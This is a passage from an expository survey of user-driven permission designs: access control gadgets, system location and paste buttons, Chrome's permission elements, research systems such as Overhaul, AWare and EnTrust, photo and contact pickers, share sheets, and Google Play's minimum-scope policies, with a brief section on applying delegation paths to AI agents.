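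The authors chose the second option as the normal case and made the third available to developers who needed more. They judged that limited changes would be enough for 73% of the relevant buttons in the Android apps they audited. They rejected a fourth approach, from an earlier research system, in which apps drew their own copy and paste buttons and only the mouse pointer was trustworthy. In their experiment, most users shown a misleading button followed its label rather than the pointer. Other researchers have kept the app's own buttons and tried to infer which permission a click implies.

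### The cost and benefit of the prototype

The changes to ServiceOS took about 2,500 lines of C#. Once the basic mechanism existed, adding a new resource took little code. The camera monitor took about 30 lines, and the content picker, the largest, took about 285. Only drag-and-drop also required changes to the kernel. Apps also needed little work. A 145-line add-in for Microsoft Word replaced its cut, copy and paste buttons with gadgets, let users insert a photo from the camera, and connected the content picker to Word's open and save functions. A browser needed about 450 lines, after which a website could embed a gadget with a single tag.

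These figures understate what a commercial system would have needed in 2012. ServiceOS already let one program display its interface inside another while keeping the two isolated from each other, which phones of the time did not support. Speed was not an obstacle. In a test of drag-and-drop events, which have to keep up with the mouse, the prototype took 0.47 milliseconds to deliver each event, compared with 0.45 for Windows.

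To estimate the security benefit, Roesner and colleagues reviewed 631 published vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. They counted 70 that involved access to the user's own resources, and judged that their design would have prevented 61 of them. These included all five clickjacking flaws, in which a site tricks the user into clicking something they did not mean to, and all seven flaws that let a site fake the user's actions. Most of the other nine involved harmful content that users themselves moved between apps, such as text containing a malicious script. The protections therefore address attacks that occurred in practice, but the estimate rests on the researchers' own classification of bugs, and an attacker who knew the design might have found other ways around it.

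### Apple's location and paste buttons

Apple introduced a system-drawn location button in iOS 15. According to Apple's *CLLocationButton* documentation, the user sees a confirmation prompt the first time they tap the button in an app. If they agree, later taps give the app temporary access to the phone's location without a prompt. If the app already has location permission, the button grants no additional access and works like an ordinary button.

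Developers can change the button's colours, font size and rounded corners, but must choose its label from a list that includes "Current Location" and "Share My Current Location". In Apple's 2021 talk *위치 버튼 소개* ("Introducing the location button"), the engineer Cindy Clarissa explained that if the button is too transparent, has too little contrast or is too small for its text, the app's code still runs when the user taps, but the app receives no authorisation. She advised developers to test their buttons in several languages, because a label that fits in English may be too long in German.

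The button also helps people who once chose "Don't Allow" change their minds. They would normally have to find the app in Settings, but if they tap the location button, the introductory prompt appears and they can start using the button. Clarissa expected people to share their location more readily this way, but gave no figures.

Since iOS 14, according to Apple, the iPhone has notified users when an app reads clipboard content copied from another app without a sign that the user intended it. Since iOS 16, an app that pastes through its own code triggers a prompt. Apple's *UIPasteControl* describes a system paste button that avoids the prompt. The developer can choose the button's colours and corner style, and whether it shows an icon, text or both.

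The paste button comes closest to one-time access as Roesner and colleagues defined it. Apple's *PasteButton* describes a version in which the app declares the types of content it accepts, and a tap delivers the matching items from the clipboard. The location button gives the app permission to fetch the location itself. Like a session grant, this permission lasts until the app is no longer in use. A store finder left open during a walk could therefore read the user's position more than once, although the user tapped only to find the nearest shop.

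### Chrome's permission elements

Browsers had already tried to reduce unwanted prompts by requiring a click or key press before a site could show one, but they could not determine what the click was for. Google's *An origin trial for a new HTML &lt;permission&gt; element* explains that a person may have clicked in frustration because the page was loading slowly, and that some sites became good at tricking people into clicking. Notes from a web standards meeting, W3C's *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024), also record that the requirement does little to filter requests.

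Chrome's developers responded with a button that the browser draws inside the page. They first tested a general permission element, which could cover the camera, microphone or location. Feedback from Apple and Mozilla persuaded them that a single element was too complex, so they switched to separate ones. The location element shipped in Chrome 144, according to Google's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026), and the camera and microphone element entered a trial.

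The draft specification, WICG's *The HTML Permission Elements*, includes most of the gadget protections from 2012, some in a stricter form. The element ignores clicks generated by the page's own code and clicks made while it is partly covered or partly off the screen. It stays inactive for 500 milliseconds after it appears, moves or comes back into full view, compared with 200 milliseconds in ServiceOS. No more than three elements for the same resource can work on a page at once. With the general element, a site that has created a camera button cannot later turn it into a location button.

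The specification has a simpler rule for embedded content than `CanEmbed`. An element never works inside a fenced frame, which isolates embedded content from the page around it. The browser chooses the button's text, and the site can choose the colours and size within limits. Text and background need a contrast ratio of at least 3, and neither can be transparent.

Chromium's *Technical README* describes a two-step process in which clicking the element opens a second screen controlled by the browser, whereas clicking a gadget grants access directly. On the general element, this screen let users allow access for the current visit or for every visit. The click therefore mainly shows that the user wants to see a prompt, so the browser can offer more help, such as a way to reverse an earlier refusal, which would not be safe to offer whenever a site requested access.

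Once a site has location permission, a click on the element fetches a new position without another prompt. The site can also set the element to fetch the position as soon as it loads, without a click, or to keep reporting it as the user moves. These options are convenient on a map, but they give the site standing access to the user's location, so the button no longer controls when the site learns it.

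Google's *Rethink web permissions* (2025) reports results from three companies that tried the general element:

| Company | How it tested the element | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Before-and-after comparison of people joining meetings in desktop Chrome | 46.9% fewer failures to turn on the camera or microphone |
| Immobiliare.it, a property site | Added the element and an explanation for users who had blocked location access | 20% increase in the success rate of location requests |
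| ZapImóveis, a property site | A/B test in which some users saw the element | 54.4% of users who had refused location access granted it when they later tried to use it |

These numbers suggest that the element helps people who get stuck after a refusal, but they are weaker evidence of how much it helps. Everyone in Zoom's test received the element, so other changes over the same period could have affected the result. Immobiliare.it added an explanation at the same time, and ZapImóveis's recovery rate has no comparison figure for users who did not see the element. ZapImóveis also found that first-time grants took slightly longer on average.

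More importantly, all three companies measured whether people granted access, but not whether they understood what they were granting or wanted the site to keep it. A manipulative button could also raise the number of grants. The protections in the specification make manipulation a less likely explanation for the results, but testing whether the element protects privacy would require asking users what they meant to allow.

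### Android's location button

In March 2026, Google's *Redefining Location Privacy* announced a location button for Android 17. Tapping it gives the app the phone's precise location for the current session, which suits tasks such as finding a nearby shop or tagging a post. A system process draws the button inside the app's window, according to *androidx.core.locationbutton*, Google's guide to the software library for adding it.

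The same guide describes several protections against tapjacking, the touchscreen form of clickjacking. If the app places anything over the button, even a translucent shadow, Android silently discards every tap. It also ignores taps if the button is less than 48 density-independent pixels (about 8 millimetres) wide or high. The padding around the button, which also responds to taps, can be only 4 to 8 of these pixels wide. Without that limit, an app could surround a small button with a large invisible target. The guide does not mention a delay like the one in Chrome.

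Developers can change the button's colours, outline, size and shape, but they have to keep the location icon. The system sets the font size according to the user's accessibility settings. Google's *Request session-based location access with the location button* lists labels such as "Use precise location", but also allows a button without text. An icon alone tells the user less about what a tap will do, and a person could easily mistake the button for one that only recentres a map.

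A prompt still appears the first time someone uses the button. Google says that repeated prompts stop once the user has consented, and a post in a Privacy Guides forum thread, also titled *Redefining Location Privacy*, says that the first use requires consent. This is close to Apple's design. On Android 16 and earlier, the app draws a matching button itself, and tapping it brings up the standard permission prompt, because the older system can't trust a button that the app drew.

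OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system, has a similar location button. According to *Using LocationButton* (2024), each tap opens a dialog until the user chooses "Allow". Access ends when the screen turns off or the app leaves the foreground. Until then, the app can request the location any number of times.

| Button | Limits on the button | Prompt after a tap | What the app receives |
|---|---|---|---|
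| Camera gadget in ServiceOS | Opaque, uncovered and in place for 200 ms | None | One photo |
| Apple's location button | Large enough for its text, with sufficient opacity and contrast | First tap only | Location access until the app is no longer in use |
| Apple's paste button | Developer can adjust colours, corners, icon and text display | None | The clipboard's contents |
| Chrome's location element | Opaque, uncovered, legible and in place for 500 ms | Yes, unless the site already has permission | Location once or continuously |
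| Android 17's location button | Uncovered, with a minimum size and limited padding | First use | Precise location access for the session |

### Getting developers to use the buttons

A developer who can get standing access through an ordinary prompt has little reason to use a button that grants less. Roesner and colleagues relied on extra prompts and stricter app reviews to make standing access less attractive. Google has gone further by making the button part of its store policy.

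Under Google's *Minimum Scope*, apps designed for Android 17 or later must use the button if they need a precise location only briefly, for example to find a cash machine or fill in a delivery address. Google expected to begin enforcing this for new and existing apps in late October 2026. An app that needs continuous access, such as a navigation app, can still request the broader permission, but the developer has to explain why the button or an approximate location would not be enough.

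Developers can also give up the broader permission in advance by marking precise location as available only through the button. Android will then not let the app obtain it any other way. If an app for finding nearby shops does this, a later bug or a change in its advertising software cannot make it request lasting access to precise location.

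## Inferring permission from ordinary clicks

Gadgets need both a new operating system and rewritten apps. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers tried to avoid one requirement or the other by inferring permission from ordinary clicks. An operating system can detect which program received a click and what that program requests next, but it has to infer whether the user clicked for the purpose of that request.

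Suppose a photo app already has permission to use the camera and microphone because it also records video. When the user taps the shutter button, the app takes a picture and also starts recording sound. The tap is genuine and the right app received it, but the user meant only to take a picture.

### Overhaul: access within two seconds of a click

Well-behaved programs usually turn on a camera or microphone just after the user clicks something in them. Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda (2016), in *Overhaul*, turned this observation into a rule, which they call input-driven access control. Their prototype modifies the Linux kernel and the X11 window system, but existing programs run unchanged. By default, no program can use the camera, microphone, clipboard or screen contents. A user who clicks a button to start a call sets off the following steps:

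1. The window system checks that the click came from a physical device and not from another program.
2. It tells the kernel which program is receiving the click, and when.
3. It passes the click to the program, which asks to open the microphone.
4. The kernel compares the time of the request with the program's most recent input. If less than two seconds have passed, it allows the request.
5. The window system shows an alert at the top of the screen for a few seconds. The alert includes a picture that the user chose earlier, so that other programs cannot forge it.

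The researchers chose a two-second limit because limits under one second could block legitimate requests. They left out clipboard alerts for usability reasons. To resist clickjacking, Overhaul ignores clicks on a window that has just appeared.

Many programs consist of several processes. A browser may receive a click in one process and open the camera in another, so Overhaul copies the time of the last input to any process that the first one starts or sends a message to. Even with this tracking, the largest slowdown in benchmarks that repeated one operation many times was 2.96%, for pasting from the clipboard.

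Overhaul would allow the photo app to record sound, because the app received a real tap less than two seconds earlier. The kernel stores the time of the tap but not its purpose. The user would see an alert only after the app had access. Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that Overhaul's guarantees are strictly weaker than those of gadgets.

Overhaul's user study does not show whether the alert would help in this case. In the study, 46 computer science students searched the web while a hidden program tried to open the camera. Overhaul blocked the attempt and showed an alert. 24 students stopped immediately to report it, 16 noticed but carried on, and 6 did not report noticing anything. The alert was about a program the students had not touched, and people may be less suspicious of an alert about an app they have just tapped.

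The rule works better against spyware that receives no clicks. One of the researchers ran a homemade spying program on two personal computers for 21 days. It collected passwords, voice recordings and pictures of bank account details on the unprotected computer, but nothing on the one with Overhaul. The test involved one person and a program that did not try to trick the user into clicking.

Overhaul also blocks some legitimate uses. In tests of 58 programs that use the camera, microphone or screen, screenshot tools could no longer take a picture after a delay, because the click had expired. Scheduled recordings cannot work either. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends that background use have its own authorisation, perhaps when the app starts, and suggests that apps may not need a separate prompt for resources they use mostly in response to the user.

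### AUDACIOUS: gadgets on an unmodified system

Unlike Overhaul, *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) leaves the operating system unchanged and brings gadgets to ordinary Android apps. The gadgets restore the link between a button and its purpose, which Overhaul lacks, but developers have to modify their apps to include them.

The design checks that the text around a gadget is not misleading, that the gadget's text contrasts with its background, and that nothing covers the gadget. It also checks that the tap lands in the right place at the right time. Ringer and colleagues combined static analysis, which examines an app's code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which examines the app as it runs.

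If a photo app's shutter button is a gadget, tapping it should not authorise a sound recording. But unmodified Android grants the microphone permission to the whole app and does not check which button the user pressed. Users therefore have to trust the analysis to find any code that reaches the microphone without going through a gadget. If the analysis misses such code, Android will not stop the app from recording.

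### AWare: approving a button on a particular screen

*AWare* (Petracca, Reineh and colleagues, 2017) is designed to link each click to a specific operation without requiring developers to change their apps. Like Overhaul, it modifies the operating system, in this case Android. It also asks the user to confirm what each button does the first time an app uses that button to reach a sensor.

AWare records each approval as an operation binding:

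b = (app, S, op, e, w, c)

Here *app* is the program, *S* is the set of sensors it wants to use, *op* is the operation, *e* is the input, and *w* is the button or other control that received the input. The description of the screen, *c*, covers the window's layout and the order in which the app's windows lead to one another. It leaves out text and images inside the window because these change in normal use.

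When the user taps a button and the app then requests a sensor, AWare looks for a matching binding. If it finds one, it allows the request without a prompt. Otherwise, it shows the button, names the app, the sensors and the operation, and asks the user to approve the combination. A new binding replaces any earlier one for the same app that partly matches it, so one button cannot accumulate several uses.

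In the photo example, the user has approved the shutter button for taking pictures. When the app also requests the microphone, the operation and sensors no longer match, so AWare prompts the user to allow or refuse video recording with that button.

Petracca and colleagues tested this attack and three others in a laboratory with 90 people in six groups of 15. In the second attack, a video button appeared on a screen that looked like one for taking photos. In the third, participants took six photos in a row, and the app swapped the photo button for a video button before the fifth photo. In the fourth, a malicious app imitated a note-taking app to record the user's voice. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in four of the groups.

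| Attack | Prompt on first use only | Input-driven access | Gadgets | AWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo button also records sound | 93% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Video button on a photo screen | 87% | 93% | 87% | 7% |
| Video button replaces photo button | 87% | 93% | 87% | 7% |
| Malicious app imitates another | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0% |

The gadget group used a modified version of Android that included the screen checks from AUDACIOUS. Gadgets stopped the first attack completely, because the app could not change what the button did. They failed against the next two because the video button was genuine and did what it showed. A trusted path cannot ensure that users look at a genuine button, and most participants tapped this one anyway, apparently relying on the rest of the screen or on habit.

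AWare's advantage came from an extra prompt at the moment of each attack, which the other groups did not get. The researchers had also told all participants that attacks on audio and video were possible, so they were probably more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that alert people refuse a clearly described attack, but weaker evidence about what they would do after weeks of harmless prompts.

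AWare required moderately more decisions from users than prompting only on first use. In a field study, 24 people used 21 popular apps for a week, and AWare required an average of 2.28 more decisions per app. Adding up the rounded averages for all the apps gives about 85 decisions per person with AWare, compared with 37 with first-use prompting. Skype required nine decisions instead of two. In Snapchat, six decisions covered an average of 5,287 operations because AWare reused them.

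AWare therefore still relies on permission prompts, although each one grants much less than an ordinary Android permission. AWare also has trouble with apps that act without a tap. Among 1,000 popular apps, it initially blocked one that takes a picture when the user smiles and another that photographs anyone who enters the wrong passcode. The researchers later added a prompt for lasting access, with a warning about the risk, for cases like the smile detector.

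### When one program gets the click and another uses it

Petracca and colleagues also objected that a malicious app could steal a click meant for another app under Overhaul by making its request first. This does not fit Overhaul's published design, which stores the time of the click with the program that received it, so a background program with no input of its own could not use that click. However, the rule for communicating processes does allow a narrower attack, because if the clicked program sends any message to a malicious one, the malicious program inherits the recent input.

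Overhaul needs this rule because programs, especially voice assistants, often pass work to other programs. *EnTrust* (Petracca, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who asks Google Assistant to take a selfie. The assistant opens a camera app, which takes the picture but also records sound and the phone's location. This resembles the earlier photo attack, except that the assistant, which received the request, did not misuse it.

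A camera gadget does not help here, because the user never touches the camera app's screen. AWare cannot follow the request from one program to the next. Overhaul could follow it if the user typed the request, but it would pass on only the time of the input, so the camera app could then use the microphone too.

EnTrust, another modified version of Android, records the whole chain, or delegation path. For the selfie, the path consists of the user's request to the assistant, the assistant's message to the camera app, and the camera app's request for a sensor. The first time a path occurs, EnTrust shows the user a prompt that names the programs and sensors involved. If the user agrees, EnTrust allows the same path in future without another prompt. A request for the microphone creates a different path, so approval to take a selfie does not cover it. In the photo app at the start of this section,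 a tap that leads to the microphone also needs its own approval, even though only one program is involved.

To build a path, EnTrust must know which input caused which request. It allows 150 milliseconds for each path and briefly delays other inputs and messages that could make the cause unclear, so it doesn't need to analyse the programs' code. This works because programs respond faster than people act. In the researchers' measurements, programs took at most 22 milliseconds to respond to an input, while inputs to the same program were at least 211 milliseconds apart. In a stress test, EnTrust delayed 1.15% of events, by at most 9 milliseconds.

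### How well people used EnTrust's prompts

The researchers compared EnTrust with Android's first-use prompts in a laboratory study of 60 people. They warned half the participants that attacks on sensors were possible and told the others only that they were testing voice assistants. The table shows the share of participants in each group of 15 for whom the attack succeeded.

| Request and attack | First-use prompts, no warning | First-use prompts, warned | EnTrust, no warning | EnTrust, warned |
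|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Create a note": the assistant also captures the screen | 87% | 53% | 20% | 0% |
| "Take a selfie": the camera app also records sound and location | 80% | 47% | 13% | 0% |
| "Deposit bank check": a camera app photographs the cheque before the bank's app opens | 67% | 53% | 7% | 0% |

Under first-use prompts, the participants who had been warned refused every malicious request they saw. About half of the attacks still succeeded because they had already given the app permission during an earlier, harmless task and Android did not ask again. EnTrust prompted every participant during every attack.

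The content of the prompts may have helped too. Among people who had received no warning, those using first-use prompts approved 9 of the 19 malicious requests they saw, while those using EnTrust approved 6 of 45. The comparison is rough because the same person could be counted up to three times. Participants refused no legitimate requests in the preliminary tasks, but Petracca and colleagues note that the study did not test harmless requests that look suspicious.

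Nine people then used EnTrust for a week with ten apps and five voice assistants. The apps needed no more prompts than under Android's usual system. Each assistant needed three or four prompts instead of one, and all the prompts came within the first 72 hours. The participants had to give each assistant the same three commands and could choose three more, so people who make more varied requests might see more prompts.

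Unlike taps, spoken requests can express the same intent in different words. EnTrust at first treated "take a selfie" and "take a picture of me" as different inputs and prompted for each. The researchers fixed this with a Google language tool that groups phrases with the same meaning, so reusing an approval depends partly on software correctly judging what the user meant.

### From voice assistants to AI agents

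According to Petracca and colleagues, a user who makes a voice request does not know which programs will carry it out or what they will do, and those programs have no information about what the user intended. Someone who asks an AI agent to complete a task is in much the same position. The agent receives the request, but its tool calls make other programs read the files or send the messages. A record of these steps could link each operation to the request that led to it.

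EnTrust's way of building that record would be hard to apply to an agent. Its 150-millisecond limit suits programs that respond almost immediately, whereas an agent may work for minutes or hours on one instruction. Its low number of prompts also depends on the same request producing the same path each time. In the field study, 87% of paths involved one handoff between programs, and the rest involved two. An agent can choose a different series of tools each time, so earlier approvals would match less often and the user would see more prompts.

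A matching path would not guarantee a safe action either. EnTrust controls which programs can collect data from a sensor, but not what they do with the data afterwards. An agent could use the same programs in the same order whether it emails a document to the right person or the wrong one.

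## Photo pickers, contact pickers and share sheets on phones

Overhaul, AWare and EnTrust all had to link a tap to its purpose. In a system picker, the purpose is already clear because the user taps a particular photo or contact and the system records which app opened the picker. Apple and Google offer pickers for both photos and contacts, and Google Play now bars many apps from asking for broad access when a picker would be enough.

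### Choosing a photo on an iPhone

Apple introduced its current photo picker with iOS 14 in 2020. According to Apple's *Meet the new Photos picker*, it works like this:

1. The app states how many items the user may select and of what type, such as photos but not videos. The default is one item.
2. The app opens the picker, which runs in its own process and shows the user the whole library.
3. The user scrolls or searches, then selects a photo. If the app accepts several, the user taps Add to confirm.
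4. The picker returns an entry for each selected photo, or an empty list if the user cancels.
5. The app uses each entry to load the photo in a format it can handle.

The app receives a copy of the photo. It can keep the copy indefinitely but can't use it to reach anything else in the library. An app can also request the identifiers of the selected photos, but it needs library permission to use them to access the originals.

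A photo file usually contains metadata, such as when and where the user took the picture. Someone who sends a picture of a sofa they want to sell may not realise that the file also includes the location of their home. iOS includes this metadata by default. Since iOS 17, an Options menu in the picker has let users remove the location before sharing a photo, according to Apple's *Embed the Photos Picker in your app* (2023). The menu doesn't work in apps that have access to the full photo library.

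The picker also looks less private than it is because it appears to be part of the app. Apple acknowledged in 2021 that some people might therefore assume the app could read their entire library, and in iOS 15 it added a section to the photo privacy settings to explain the difference. Few users could tell from the screen alone whether they were looking at a system picker or a grid drawn by an app with full access.

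### Choosing a photo on Android

A system component draws Android's photo picker, which shows the newest photos first and can include photos stored in a cloud service such as Google Photos. For each photo the user selects, the app receives an address (a URI) and the right to read the photo at that address. The app needs no storage permission. According to Google's developer reference, the address is read-only, so the app can't edit or delete the original.

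By default, access lasts until the phone restarts or the app stops. An app that needs longer, for example to upload a large video in the background, can have the system extend its access without asking the user, as Google explains in its picker guide. The Storage Access Framework, Android's file chooser, works similarly.

Recent versions let an app influence what the user sees in the picker without seeing it itself. An app can open the picker at a particular album or at search results. For example, an expenses app could supply the word "receipt", and the picker would show the user matching photos but return only the ones the user chose. In Android 17, an app can also stop users from selecting files that are too large or images whose resolution is too low.

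An app can also open the picker with photos already selected if the user previously picked them for that app. Deselecting one of these photos doesn't revoke the app's access to it, although a user could reasonably expect it to.

Android and iOS also have opposite defaults for location, with Android's picker removing it from a photo unless the app asks for it. In August 2026, Google added a prompt to the picker for apps that do ask. According to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026), the prompt reads "Include location info?", and the system remembers the answer for that app. Users can change it later with a button in the corner of the picker. The prompt makes sense, since tapping a photo doesn't show whether the user wants to share where they took it. But the answer also covers photos the user hasn't picked yet. Someone who includes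 the location of a mountain view will also include the location of a later picture taken at home, unless they remember to press the button.

### Pickers inside an app's own screen

A full-screen picker covers whatever the user was doing, which is awkward in the middle of a conversation. Both systems can therefore place the picker inside the app's layout.

On an iPhone, developers choose the embedded picker's size and position and can hide its search bar, toolbar and buttons. A compact version shows a single row of photos. iOS still draws the picker in a separate process. The first time an embedded picker appears, iOS explains that the app can access only the photos the user selects, and a badge marks the picker as private.

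Google's *Embedded photo picker* describes a similar version for phones with Android 14 or later and recent enough system updates. The system draws the picker on a special surface within the app and prevents anything from covering it, a protection that access control gadgets also have. Google's *The Embedded Photo Picker* advises developers to plan for the space as they would for an advertising banner. Developers can choose an accent colour, but not one that is almost black or almost white.

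Google Messages uses this picker below its camera button. The user taps a photo, sees a large preview and can tap again to remove it. Google points out that the picker lets users choose from their whole cloud library, while the ordinary photo permission covers only files on the phone. The picker is therefore both more private and more useful here, and Messages no longer has to request the permission.

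Embedded pickers can deliver each photo as soon as the user taps it, without an Add button. This is convenient, but a mistaken tap gives the app a photo before the user can reconsider. On Android, deselecting a photo withdraws the app's access to it, unless the app had selected the photo in advance. The app still keeps any copy it has already made.

### Partial access to the photo library

An app that shows its own gallery has to request access to the photo library. The system then shows a permission prompt with an option to share only some photos. The user selects them in a grid much like the picker's, but the app gets ongoing access to the selection.

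Apple calls this the limited library. Photos that the app creates join the selection automatically, according to WWDC Notes' *Handle the Limited Photos Library in your app*, but the app can't use the user's albums or shared cloud photos. If an older app checks its permission, iOS reports full access, so the app works as usual with what appears to be a small library.

The limited library and the picker work independently. Suppose a user has shared ten photos with an app. The app can still open the picker, which shows the entire library, and the user can pick an eleventh photo. The app receives that photo, but its standing access still covers only the original ten. To extend that access, the app has to open a separate selection screen.

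This separation keeps a single choice from turning into lasting access, but it can confuse developers. In the Apple developer forum thread *PHPickerViewController in limited library mode*, a developer describes an app that saves the identifiers of picked photos to load them again later. If a photo was outside the limited library, the app couldn't load it even from the picker's result. The developer's only workaround seemed to be to show the user an error message saying the photo hadn't loaded.

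Android 14 added a similar option. The photos a user selects through the permission prompt stay available to the app until the user deselects them, and an app can ask for only the most recent selection. Google warns developers that building their own gallery takes extensive work and that users can refuse the permission or limit it. Users who limit it may have to choose the same photo twice, first on the system's screen to share it with the app and then in the app's gallery to use it.

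Apple has also tried to make people more cautious about full access. In iOS 17, the prompt shows how many photos and videos are in the library and warns that the app may get their locations and captions, according to 9to5Mac (2023). iOS also alerts users to apps that already have full access.

### Contacts

A contact record may hold a phone number, several addresses and a birthday, and an app that sends text messages needs only the number. Android 17 therefore introduced a contact picker that separates the choice of person from the choice of details. Android Open Source Project's *Android Contact Picker* describes the process:

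1. The app lists the details it wants, such as phone numbers.
2. The picker shows the contacts that have those details. A compulsory notice tells the user what the app has requested.
3. The user selects one or more people. The usual limit is 50 and the maximum is 100.
4. The picker saves the selection in a temporary store, linked to the app's ID, and gives the app an address for it.
5. The app reads the requested details from that address. It gets nothing else from the contact records.

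Only the system picker can write to the store, so an app can't fake a selection. A regular cleanup removes entries that are more than 24 hours old. The address then stops working, but the app can still keep someone's phone number, since Google expects apps to save the details as soon as they receive them. Android Developers Blog (2026) gives group invitations as an example of when a user might pick several people.

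Apple has long had a contact picker that gives an app the chosen contacts without a permission prompt. iOS 18 added partial access, in which the system first asks whether to share contacts at all, then whether to share all of them or only some. According to Apple's *Accessing the contact store*, an app with limited access can read, edit and delete the selected contacts and any it creates. Apps that had full access before the update kept it.

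The same system includes a contact access button, which iOS draws inside the app's search results. Suppose a user has shared five contacts with a messaging app and now wants to write to Anna, who isn't one of them. The user types "Anna" into the app's search field, and the app passes the text to the button, which shows Anna's entry. The app can't read the entry until the user taps it. The tap adds Anna to the contacts the app can read, without a prompt.

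The button works only because the user has already answered a prompt. According to Apple, if they refused access, tapping the button brings the prompt back. If they allowed full access, the button doesn't appear. An app can also open a larger screen where the user adds or removes several contacts at once. iOS then reports the added contacts to the app, but not the removed ones.

Tapping Anna's name gives the app more access than selecting her in Android's picker would. The app keeps access to her record, so the user doesn't have to pick her again for every message. That access includes details the app doesn't need for the message, though developers need Apple's approval to read notes. According to WWDC Notes, Apple believes that with this button, apps should rarely need full, ongoing access to contacts.

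| Method | Permission prompt | What the app receives | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone photo picker | None | A copy of each selected photo | The app can keep the copy |
| Android photo picker | Only about location, if the app asks for it | Read access to each selected photo | Until the phone restarts or the app stops, or longer if the app extends it |
| iPhone limited library | Before the selection | The selected photos and any the app creates | Until the user changes the selection |
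| Android selected photos | Before the selection | The selected photos and videos | Until the user deselects them |
| Android 17 contact picker | None | The requested details of each selected contact | About a day, though the app can keep what it has read |
| iPhone contact access button | Once, before first use | The chosen contact's record | Until the user removes the contact |

### Share sheets

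A person using a picker starts in the app that needs a photo. A share sheet works in the opposite direction: the person starts with the photo and then chooses where to send it. On Android, a photo passes from a gallery to a messaging app in these steps:

1. The user opens the photo in the gallery and taps Share.
2. The gallery gives Android the photo's address and marks it as readable by the receiving app.
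3. Android shows the share sheet, a list of apps and people that can receive a photo.
4. The user taps the messaging app.
5. Android records that the messaging app may read this address, and opens the app's sending screen.
6. The messaging app uses the address to load the photo.

The messaging app needs no photo permission. It can normally read the photo at that address only until the user leaves the screen that received it. CommonsWare's *Uri Access Lifetime* (2020) compares the address to a web link that works only while the user is logged in, and warns developers that an address that opens today may not work tomorrow. An app that needs to keep the photo has to copy it.

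On an iPhone, the receiving app supplies a share extension, a small program that handles shared items. When the user taps the app's icon in the share sheet, iOS starts the extension in its own process and gives it an object it can use to load the photo, much like the one a picker returns. The extension usually shows a screen where the user can add a caption and tap Post. It then uploads the photo or saves it in storage shared with the main app, and closes. The main app doesn't have to be running, and it gains no access to the photo library.

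Share sheets restrict the receiving app but do little to restrict the sending app. A gallery app draws its own Share button and decides which photo to pass on, so a malicious gallery app could send a different photo from the one the user selected. It would gain little by doing this, because it already has the photos and could upload them itself.

Photos can lose their location data this way too. In *ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission required to prevent stripping exif data when transferring files*, Lund (2025) reported to the software project KDE that photos shared from Android arrived on another device without their GPS data. The app that transferred them lacked a separate Android permission for photo locations. Even apps that can read the whole library need this permission to get unaltered metadata, according to Google's *Access media files from shared storage*.

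Sharing can also replace access to contacts. To let users invite friends, an app could read the address book and show a list, or it could put the invitation in a share sheet. With a share sheet, the user sends the invitation from an email or messaging app that already has the friend's details, so the inviting app doesn't need to identify the friend.

Drag and drop does the same thing in one movement, since the user drags the photo onto the app that should receive it. On Apple's devices, the receiving app loads the photo as it would from a picker. On Android, the sending app has to make the photo's address readable to other apps, and the receiving app then gets temporary permission to open it without a prompt.

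### Google Play's photo and video policy

Developers were slow to adopt Android's photo picker voluntarily. During early testing of Android 14, XDA Developers wrote that far too few apps used it, and that Google was experimenting with opening it when an app asked for the older file picker. In October 2023, Google announced a rule for its app store instead.

An early version of Google's policy separated apps by how often they used photos. Apps that used them only occasionally, such as to upload a profile picture, a playlist image or a photo of a cheque, had to give up broad access. Apps that needed them frequently, such as social, messaging and photo-editing apps, could apply to keep it.

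Under the current rule in Google's *Understanding Restricted Permissions with minimum scope alternatives*, an app for Android 13 or later can request the broad photo and video permissions only if its core functionality would not work with a system picker. This is a better test of least privilege than frequency of use. People often send photos in a messaging app, but they choose each one, so frequent use alone doesn't show that the app needs the rest of the library. A gallery app does need it, because its purpose is to show and organise everything.

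Developers who want to keep the permissions have to submit a declaration explaining why a picker is not enough. Google originally set a deadline of 31 October 2024 for declarations and blocked updates to apps that missed it, although developers could request an extension until 29 January 2025. It later moved the date for full compliance to 28 May 2025, and since then it has been able to remove apps that break the rule. Private apps and those for managing company devices are exempt. Developers can also use another system picker. Apps that qualify for broad access must still make a reasonable effort to work for users who refuse it.

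### Policies on contacts and location in 2026

On 15 April 2026, Google announced a similar policy for contacts, which became compulsory on 28 October for apps designed for Android 17 or later. These apps can ask to read the whole address book only if their core functionality needs more than the contact picker provides. Google lists contact managers, backup tools, keyboards and services that match users with friends as common cases for broad access. Inviting someone, sharing a file or choosing a person to pay normally doesn't qualify for it.

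Google's *Preview* (2026) also prohibits apps from publishing non-public contact details without permission from the people they belong to. A user can give an app a friend's phone number without the friend having any say. A picker limits this problem to the contacts the user selects.

The new contact picker requires Android 17 or later, whereas Google has made the photo picker available on phones running versions as old as Android 4.4. Apps that support earlier versions than Android 17 need another way to get contacts on those phones. On phones that have the new contact picker, Android redirects many requests for the older one to it.

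Google plans to restrict changes to contacts next. An app with permission to edit contacts can currently change all of them (Schenck, 2026, *Android is locking down permissions to keep apps from messing with your contacts*). Google wants to separate individual edits from bulk ones, and the first parts of the new system are due in an update to Android 17. In 2027, most apps will have to use a system editing screen, according to GadgetBond's *Android is replacing WRITE_CONTACTS with system editors* (2026). User-driven access would then cover changing data as well as reading it. For instance, an app could propose a new phone number for a contact, and the user would save it on the system's screen.

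Google's April announcement also introduced the rule on when apps must use Android's location button. From 27 January 2027, Google Play will ask developers to justify the broadest location access, according to *Android 17* (Guyot, 2026).

### What developers objected to

Many apps already had their own photo galleries, designed to match the rest of the app. Under Google's rules, having one does not justify broad access. Google explained in its early policy that if an app needs only the photos users select in its gallery, it doesn't need access to the others. In their post, van Maaren and Walker acknowledge that some developers built custom pickers to give users a tailored experience, and cite Snapchat as a company that switched to the system picker. They include praise from a Snapchat product manager but no figures on how the change affected users. Google's embedded picker is a more practical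 answer for these developers because its size and colour can be adjusted.

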